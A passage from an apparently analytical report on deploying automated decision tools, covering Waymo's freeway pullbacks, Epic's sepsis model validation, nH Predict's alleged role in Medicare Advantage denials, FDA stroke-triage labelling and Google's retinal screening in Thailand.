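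Barring Waymo from freeways leads to more crashes if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Nobody can estimate the increase well until Waymo publishes a freeway crash rate.

### Why Waymo could withdraw quickly

Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving within a day of the May incidents. It could do so because it dispatches every car and did not need customers to change their behavior or accept an update. It also installed the software repair quickly, starting on June 16 and finishing by June 29.

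Central control would have helped little if nobody had been prepared to use it. The Field Safety Committee could restrict freeway driving before anyone knew the cause of a fault, and it did so even though freeway rides were central to Waymo's competition with Uber and Lyft. The committee responded more slowly to a single incident. The first Phoenix car drove into roadworks on April 11, but the committee did not begin its review until April 20, the day after five more incidents.

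Six days after the Route 101 incident, the DMV added a limit that Waymo could not lift by itself. Because the permit lists types of road, the agency could remove freeways and leave the city service running. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service may hesitate longer, since it would strand hundreds of thousands of riders over a problem on one kind of road. New California rules also let emergency officials send an electronic geofencing request, and the company must then direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

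Waymo's conduct only partly fits the theories of drift. It expanded its service in steps that promised more business, as Rasmussen would predict, but it also pulled back three times in eight months. The engineers Vaughan studied came to accept O-ring damage as a normal risk, whereas Waymo declared its cars' behavior a safety defect. Waymo's returns to service resemble her account more closely. On two occasions it analyzed the incidents, made changes and resumed freeway driving, but each time its cars drove into roadworks again.

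## Epic's hospital prediction scores

Epic Systems writes the prediction scores in its health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Each hospital decides whether to switch the scores on, what value should trigger an alert, and whether to test them first. No one can therefore stop their use everywhere with one decision, as Waymo could with its freeway rides because it runs all its cars.

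The Epic Sepsis Model became the best known of these scores. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis, so a reliable warning a few hours ahead would help.

### What Epic built the sepsis model on

Every 15 minutes, the model turns information already in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. The first version, released in 2018, is a fixed formula that multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. Every hospital received the same weights. Epic set them using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

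To build such a formula, a developer has to label past patients as septic or not. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that both choices are a problem, because hospitals bill differently and a model built this way predicts when clinicians will recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

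Epic told customers in an information sheet that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. That figure was based on Epic's own definition of sepsis and the places where Epic had tested the model. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

### The Michigan test

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, was one of Epic's customers. Karandeep Singh, who chaired its machine learning committee, found that nobody had independently validated the model. He and his colleagues checked the model's scores for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria similar to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

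The AUC was 0.63. The researchers also looked at what would happen if a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. The model would flag 18% of hospitalizations, with a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Per 1,000 hospitalizations, that gives:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

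The benefit was smaller than the 22 correct alerts suggest, because doctors were already treating most of those patients. The study counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. By that standard, about 23 of the 66 septic patients were treated late or not at all, and the model flagged only 5 of them. Staff would have had to respond to alerts on 181 patients to find those 5.

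Repeated alerts would have added to the workload. If staff reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6, they would make 109 assessments for each case of sepsis that developed within the next four hours. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the model produced so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

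The study measured the model's accuracy, so it does not show that the model harmed patients. Missing a case harms a patient only if staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance. Of the patients the model missed, 60% still received antibiotics on time.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. That is true, but the model caught only a third of the cases even at that threshold, and it would have caught fewer at a higher one. Raising the threshold would not have changed the AUC.

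Epic also said that the study had left out the validation and tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model (Tech Brew, 2021). This is a reasonable criticism of the study as a measure of what the model could achieve. But by Epic's own account, a hospital that used the model without local tuning was using it outside its tested conditions.

The dispute over the definition of sepsis is harder to settle. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. But Epic's definition favors the model. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests or antibiotics, and those orders go into the record the model uses, so the score can rise because the doctor has already acted. An alert at that point may be correct, but it comes too late to be useful.

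University of Michigan researchers later tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,000 hospitalized adults. The model appeared accurate when they included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC in that study fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers kept only predictions made before treatment. This is the most damaging result for the first version because it covers the period when a warning could help.

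Epic's best evidence is from hospitals that reported fewer deaths. Epic cited a 22% fall in sepsis mortality at Prisma Health in South Carolina and a 7% fall in sepsis deaths at Yale. The alerts could have saved lives even if the score was mediocre, for instance by making staff check patients more often. But sepsis mortality can also appear to fall because staff who are looking for sepsis diagnose more mild cases. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study suggesting that the model improved outcomes, a comparison of patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. They judged the study to be at high risk of this kind of bias.

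### Accuracy depended on the hospital

A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022 tested whether the first model's accuracy varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One possible reason is that very sick patients often have abnormal test results and vital signs whether or not they have sepsis. The researchers suggested that the model might be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill, although hospitals with many sepsis cases have more reason to want it.

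Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and it defines sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also train it on their own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, after each had adjusted it to local data. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

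| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

On the same patients, the second version did better than the first at every site. The first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. At least 74% of the second version's alerts were still false at every site.

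The thresholds are the clearest evidence that each hospital needs its own test. Michigan had to set the alert at 14 to catch as many cases as Emory caught at 37, so it would have missed more patients at Emory's setting. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct, partly because sepsis was three times as common there.

These figures leave out some patients. Epic advises against relying on the score in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count, so the model could not give a reliable warning for them. All four systems had adjusted the model, so the study does not show how well it works without local training.

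The AUC also depends on what researchers count as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports that the second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers used only each patient's highest score before sepsis or discharge, and 0.62 when they judged every 15-minute score separately. The lower figure is more relevant to a nurse who sees an alert and must decide whether the patient needs attention now.

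By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organizations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it and found it worked well enough, while others may not have had the staff to move to a version that needs local training.

### The Deterioration Index in COVID-19

Epic also sells a more general score, the Deterioration Index, which estimates whether a hospital patient is about to become much sicker. Epic developed it before the pandemic, using data that included no COVID-19 patients. In spring 2020, hospitals began using it to help decide which COVID-19 patients needed closer attention, before anyone had published an independent test on people with the disease.

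Singh and other Michigan researchers later tested the index on 392 COVID-19 hospitalizations from March 9 to May 20, 2020. In 103 of them (26%), the patient deteriorated, meaning they needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The AUC was 0.79, much better than the sepsis model's at the same hospital. At a high threshold, the index flagged 14% of patients, and 74% of those deteriorated, but it caught only 39% of all the patients who deteriorated. The index was useful for identifying a small high-risk group, but a low score did not make it safe to watch a patient less closely.

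Hospitals had a stronger reason to use an untested score for COVID-19 than for sepsis. They were short of beds and staff, and patients could worsen suddenly. Because the disease was new, no tool could have had a long record with it, and doctors using their own judgment also had little experience. But the Michigan test needed only about ten weeks of patients from one health system. Urgency can justify using the index in March 2020, but it is a weaker excuse for a large hospital that had still not checked its results by the end of that summer.

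### Why hospitals switched the scores on

The sepsis model probably spread so widely mainly because it was convenient. Researchers had published many sepsis models, but few hospitals adopted them, because someone had to connect each one to the hospital's records and alerts. Epic had already built its model into its software and did not charge for it. The Michigan researchers attributed the model's spread to this ease of integration and to loose federal regulation.

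In July 2021 STAT reported that Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its prediction tools. Epic made these payments through its "honor roll" program, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The program began in 2017 and could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to a hospital that started using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades.

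Epic replied that the program was voluntary and that hospitals needed an early-warning model for sepsis to qualify, but could use another company's or build their own. That weakens the charge that Epic was paying hospitals to use its own sepsis model. But a hospital could qualify at no cost by switching on Epic's model, while a competing model would cost money and take work. Glenn Cohen, a health law specialist at Harvard, objected that Epic did not publish how it calculated the awards and promoted its adoption rates without explaining that it had helped pay for them. The reporting does not show how many hospitals would have adopted the model without the payments.

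The federal government also judges hospitals partly on sepsis, using a standard called SEP-1, so a sepsis alert could look like a way to improve both a hospital's SEP-1 results and its care. Singh thought the first version would not improve the SEP-1 results.

Testing, by contrast, was expensive. Some hospitals told STAT that the sepsis model helped patients after they had refined it, but that refining it took at least a year. Switching the model on was cheaper and easier than testing it, so these pressures resemble the cost and effort gradients in Rasmussen's theory. The theory also describes gradual steps, which are harder to see within a single hospital because it could start using the model with one decision.

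### Local validation and silent trials

The simplest *local validation* is to run a model on a hospital's past records and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. This is quick, but it can flatter the model if the records include information that staff entered later than the time of the prediction. A *silent trial* avoids this problem by running the model on current patients without showing anyone the results:

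1. The hospital connects the model to live records and stores every score where clinicians cannot see it.
2. After the patients have left, analysts determine who had sepsis and when it began.
3. They calculate how many cases each possible threshold would have caught, how early, and with how many false alerts.
4. The hospital decides whether to show the alerts, to whom and at what threshold.

Hiding the scores matters because doctors' responses to an alert can make it look correct. Under Sepsis-3, a common research definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if a doctor orders both a culture (a test for microbes) and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient without sepsis may count as a true case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, which began after the four systems had switched the new alerts on. They found no significant change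 in sepsis rates afterwards, which suggests the effect was small.

They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the four systems already depended on the alerts for patient care. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to run a silent trial before first using a model, because they may be unwilling to hide its output once staff rely on it.

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, ran such a trial before deciding whether to use Epic's second version. It trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, and from March to August 2024 it recorded the model's scores without showing them to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues analysed 198,494 encounters and, using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, found an AUC of 0.89, slightly above the range of 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic reported.

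The trial also showed how much work the alerts would create. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would have flagged 212 of every 1,000 encounters, 24 of them correctly, and missed about 5 cases. The median warning time was 3.4 hours. Accuracy also varied within the hospitals, with an AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Based on these results, a hospital could show alerts only in emergency departments, a form of usage gating.

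The results also changed with the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under a version of the government's SEP-1 standard and 0.85 under the CDC's definition. The positive predictive value was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under the SEP-1 version and 5.9% under the CDC's definition. A vendor and a hospital can therefore report quite different accuracy for the same scores without either making a mistake.

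A silent trial cannot show whether patients do better, because nobody acts on the scores. It also delays any benefit if the model works. A hospital can shorten the delay by ending the trial once it has enough sepsis cases for a reliable estimate, but a small hospital may need a long time to collect them.

Many hospitals don't test models on their own patients. In *Health Affairs* in 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey in which about 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to do these checks, which suggests money is one obstacle. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a quick check of past records could count the same as a six-month silent trial.

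### The federal disclosure rule and its repeal

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required companies that supply predictive tools in certified health record software to tell hospitals how they built and tested those tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the certification program. Its rule lists 31 items, including the tool's intended uses and patients, uses the developer warns against, training data, validation results and plans for monitoring. Developers must also manage the risks of their tools.

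The rule would have helped a hospital considering the first sepsis model by letting it see that the data came from three health systems and that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. The hospital still could not have learned from this information how well the model worked on its own patients. The rule also doesn't stop anyone from using a tool outside its intended use. Hospitals can use the information to decide on limits, but they have to set and enforce those limits themselves.

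ONC is now removing these requirements. It proposed the change in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation*. It issued the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026, and the repeal takes effect on December 28. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC dropped 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but still removed the AI disclosures.

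Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from a physician's blog, gives ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and ONC considers algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

ONC is probably right that few doctors read the disclosures at the bedside. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee these tools. Those staff need the information before a doctor sees an alert. ONC's argument about the FDA is also weak, because many prediction tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

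Hospitals can still require the same 31 items in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large health system may have the lawyers and bargaining power to do this. A small hospital that already depends on Epic for its records has less bargaining power and is less likely to be able to afford its own tests.

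## nH Predict: a length-of-stay estimate in insurance decisions

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. Hospital staff use Epic's hospital prediction scores to decide which patients to check, but nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that helps insurers decide what to pay for. NaviHealth describes the estimate as a guide to care. Patients and former employees allege that it came to set the date on which payment stopped, which would give the same number far more consequence.

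The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when it pays for less care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that an average nursing facility stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary UnitedHealthcare sells more Medicare Advantage plans than any other company, bought naviHealth in May 2020. NaviHealth also worked for Humana and several regional insurers.

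### An average of similar patients

In *Finalist*, a collection of their investigations for STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) describe how nH Predict works. A case manager enters the patient's diagnoses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet. The program finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and returns an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it predicted a stay of 17 days.

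Several former employees found the program helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. A family can use an average length of stay to plan for a homecoming even if the estimate turns out to be a week off. But if an insurer stops paying on the predicted date, patients who recover more slowly than average lose coverage too early.

NaviHealth had published no study of the program's accuracy and could not point Ross and Herman to a peer-reviewed one. Outsiders therefore don't know how far off the estimates usually are, which matters even when staff use them only as a guide. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, told the reporters that how long people stay also depends on money, family support and whether they can get around their homes. NaviHealth says its database includes other Medicare Advantage members. If insurers stopped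 paying early for some of them, those short stays would lead the program to predict short stays for later patients too.

### Cases, messages and staff targets

In June 2019 the program predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified. She could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help, and a federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Her case is good evidence that the estimate influenced one decision, but reporters and lawyers are more likely to hear about cases like hers than about ones that went well.

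In internal messages from 2021, NaviHealth employees in at least two states complained that the company's physicians had ended payment for patients whom the employees had marked as not ready to leave. Some of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care.

Company documents show that in 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the program predicted, and that in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her partly for missing the target and partly for late paperwork. The evidence about how managers enforced the targets comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

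### How much room a 1% target leaves

For a patient predicted to stay 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Recovery times vary by far more than that, so applying the target to each patient would turn the estimate into a rule. But NaviHealth measured the total across many patients, which allows some to stay longer if others leave early.

| Patients | Predicted days in total | Extra days allowed at 3% | Extra days allowed at 1% |
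|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at 20 days | 20 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10, at 10 days each | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 27, at 20 days each | 540 | 16.2 | 5.4 |

One case manager had 27 patients at the time of the investigation. With a caseload like the one in the last row, a single patient who needed an extra week would use up the whole allowance unless another patient left early.

Chance alone would often push a caseload of this size over the limit. If the predictions are correct on average and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of five days, the total for 27 patients has a standard deviation of about 26 days (5 × √27). The total would then exceed the prediction by more than the 5.4-day allowance about 42% of the time, and the case manager could prevent this only by getting some patients out sooner.

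The target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If a patient was predicted to stay 20 days but returned to hospital on day 5, the unused 15 days would offset longer stays by the case manager's other patients, so a failed recovery could improve the case manager's results.

NaviHealth replied that the target used company-wide data, was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Across 10,000 patients, chance variation would mostly cancel out, so a 1% gap between predicted and actual stays could be a useful sign that the program was predicting badly. But the document that set the target for 2023 listed it among a case manager's performance goals. It also made staff responsible for closing a gap, even though the predictions might have been at fault.

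### UnitedHealth's position

UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care or rewarding employees for doing so. It says medical directors make every adverse decision, using Medicare's coverage criteria. NaviHealth also says the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations".

Ross and Herman agree that a physician made the final decision. But case managers assembled the medical records, ran the program and chose whether to ask for more time or recommend a denial. A target could therefore influence a case before a physician saw it. The physician could check the estimate only by examining the patient's records independently. In 2021 a naviHealth supervisor told staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said that the company was unaware of that complaint and that it trained its physicians to read the whole file.

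UnitedHealth also has a reasonable argument for shorter stays. Nursing facilities have long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to get an infection. Some studies cited by the Senate subcommittee found that Medicare Advantage patients did as well as or better than those in traditional Medicare while using less of this care. Those studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, before the targets. An average benefit also doesn't justify ending payment for a patient who still needs a drip.

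Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth unit that included naviHealth, reported with colleagues in 2022 that naviHealth saved more than 20% per episode of care. STAT estimated UnitedHealth's savings at several hundred million dollars a year. Tightening the target from 3% to 1% looks like the movement toward lower cost that Rasmussen described, but it was planned, since managers wrote the step down and measured it. The practice began before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, since Walter's insurer had stopped her payments almost a year earlier.

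### What the Senate figures measure

The subcommittee obtained figures that insurers do not have to publish. They show how often three companies initially refused requests to admit Medicare Advantage patients to care after hospital:

| Year | UnitedHealthcare, all such care | UnitedHealthcare, nursing facilities | Humana, nursing facilities | CVS, nursing facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
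| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 19.0% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare moved this work to naviHealth in 2021, and its refusal rate for nursing facility admissions was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. These figures are weak evidence about nH Predict, although the timing is suggestive. They count refused admissions, whereas the main allegation concerns payments that stopped during a stay. The rate had also nearly tripled by 2020, before the move. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare was introducing other automated tools in the same period, and one of them produced more denials in the company's tests.

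A January 2022 presentation describes a naviHealth employee completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it meant that the program decided admissions.

Counting how often payment stopped on or just after the predicted date, and comparing this with how long patients needed care, would give more direct evidence. In 2026 two senators asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for some of the missing data, including how many notices ending coverage they had sent and how long patients had stayed when the notices were sent. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, gives July 28 as the deadline for answers.

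### The alleged 90% error rate

Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, according to Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). They base the figure on the share of appealed denials that were later overturned, so it doesn't measure how many days the predictions were off.

Patients are more likely to appeal a denial if they have a strong case, a determined relative or a nursing home that will help, so the share of appealed denials that are overturned probably exaggerates the error rate among all denials. Some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, which would bias the figure the other way. Figures from content moderation appeals have the same weakness.

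The complaint also alleges that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist. If that is the share of denials that patients contest, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

Federal inspectors avoided this problem by reviewing a sample of denials whether or not anyone had appealed. In their 2019 sample, 13% of the requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused met Medicare's rules. This figure covers many insurers and kinds of care, so it is not an error rate for nH Predict either. A proper test would have independent doctors judge a random sample of the stays UnitedHealth stopped paying for, without showing them the predictions.

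Appeals also gave patients limited protection. A former case manager said that when a patient won an appeal, her supervisor told her to request new records immediately so that naviHealth could issue another denial within days. NaviHealth said that repeated denials could follow a change in the patient's situation or a disagreement with the outside reviewer.

### Medicare's rule on algorithms

A Medicare rule issued in April 2023 took effect in January 2024. It requires insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the specific patient's circumstances and bars them from relying on software that does not account for those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end care on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.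 CMS repeated in a February 2024 memo that insurers could use predictions to assist them.

Before nH Predict existed, a federal judge ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that nursing home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that blanket rules could not replace it.

The rule clearly prohibits a system that stops payment automatically on day 17. The rule is harder to apply when a doctor signs the denial after a case manager with a 1% target has recommended it. The subcommittee criticized CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a prediction from influencing the individual assessment, and recommended that insurers' internal committees write rules to prevent such influence. CMS can fine insurers or stop them from enrolling new members, but Ross and Herman report that the fines are usually trivial for an insurer and enrollment bans are rare.

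In November 2023, before the rule took effect, NaviHealth told the staff who reviewed admission requests to stop following a set of strict internal restrictions. It attributed the change to a routine review and denied that federal scrutiny was the reason. The company does not appear to have announced whether it kept the 1% target after 2023.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his care that July, and his estate and other members' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They want to represent all members in the same position.

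In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. To win on this point, they have to show that UnitedHealth let nH Predict replace those clinicians, but they do not have to prove that it was inaccurate.

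The contract is a narrower limit than Medicare's rule because it depends on wording that the insurer chose and could change in later plans. But the contract claim has survived where other claims have failed. In July 2026 a federal appeals court in California upheld the dismissal of a separate suit over how UnitedHealthcare markets its plans, again because federal law overrides state law (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*).

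The contract claim has also forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal records. The company had asked to begin with evidence on whether the program replaced physicians in the eight named plaintiffs' cases, according to Midpage (2025). Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that on March 9, 2026, the court ordered much broader disclosure, including records on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' judgment. These records could show whether the company used the estimate internally the way it publicly described.

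The case has not reached trial. On September 1, 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). The new defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. It matters because the plaintiffs seek damages based on what members paid for their plans. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, denies wrongdoing and argues that the members' cases are too different to try together. At that point the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other members, and it does not appear to have ruled since on whether nH Predict replaced clinicians' decisions.

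## Imaging and screening tools: a label compared with a built-in refusal

The dispute over nH Predict is about whether an insurer treated an estimate as a decision. Hospitals run a similar risk with software that flags suspected strokes. The FDA cleared it only to prioritize urgent scans, but little except the label stops a doctor from treating a flag as a diagnosis. A maker can also build the limit into the product, so that the software gives no result when an image is too poor to judge. Google tried such a system in Thai eye clinics, where the refusals caused enough trouble that Google changed what happened after an image was rejected.

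### Software that reorders the queue

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. Treatment works better the sooner it starts, so hospitals use programs that examine each brain scan as it arrives and alert doctors to a suspected blockage. Fierce Biotech's *FDA says stroke-spotting AI hasn't replaced doctors yet* names Viz.ai and RapidAI among the makers. The programs move suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue, but a radiologist still reads every scan.

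On April 11, 2022, the FDA wrote to health care providers to remind them what the software was for. In the letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the agency said that information from real-world use suggested some providers might not know this, and that relying on the software for diagnosis could lead to missed strokes, injury or death. It did not report how many hospitals were using the software for diagnosis or describe any patient who had been harmed.

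A patient whose scan triggers no alert may still have a blockage. The program can miss a blockage of the kind it was designed to find, and it may not be designed or tested for every artery in the brain. Each product covers different arteries, so the FDA told doctors to check the label or ask the manufacturer.

Some invented figures show why doctors might rely on a missing alert anyway. Suppose a program catches 90% of blockages in the arteries it was tested on and flags 10% of all other scans:

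| 1,000 scans | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Blockage in an artery the program was tested on | 90 | 10 |
| Blockage in another artery | 2 | 18 |
| No blockage | 88 | 792 |
| Total | 180 | 820 |

A doctor who stopped checking the scans without an alert would miss 28 of the 120 blockages, almost a quarter. The doctor might go months without learning of a mistake, because about 97% of those scans are clear.

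When the hospital uses the program as intended, the radiologist finds those 28 later in the queue, where they may wait behind 88 flagged scans that turn out to be clear. The hospital has to weigh this delay for the patients the program misses against faster treatment for the other 92.

### Why the label binds the seller more than the doctor

A US company may market a device only for the uses the FDA has authorized, but doctors can lawfully use it for others, a practice called *off-label use*. BioWorld's report on the letter, *FDA advises on intended use of software*, made this point. Federal law bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device. The agency could therefore act against a company that advertised its triage program for ruling out strokes, but it could only advise doctors who used the program that way. Hospital rules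 and the threat of a malpractice suit limit doctors more strongly.

There is a good case for letting doctors depart from a label when they know they are doing so and have weighed the evidence. Companies have little reason to pay for trials in children or in people with rare diseases, and those patients would lose useful treatments if doctors had to follow every label. The FDA, however, was worried about doctors who did not know that their use was off-label.

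Time pressure makes over-reliance on these tools more likely. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thought any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient with little time. FDA's later guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to fail to act because they received no alert. The bias grows when a decision is urgent, because there is less time to consider other information.

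A shortage of radiologists would add to the problem. If one radiologist covers several hospitals overnight, a stroke team may have the program's result long before their report. The FDA has not published evidence on whether short-staffed hospitals misuse the programs more often, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

The maker can't easily prevent this misuse with software, because when a program sends alerts about some scans, the others will seem clear. A hospital could do more, for example by setting its record system to keep every suspected stroke case open until a radiologist has signed the report.

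### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't find it early. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. To meet the target, each specialist would have had to do 13,500 screenings a year, or 37 every day. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an April 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, Google's system could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

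For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's system. Google had trained the system on high-quality images and, to protect its accuracy, designed it to reject any image below a set standard of quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

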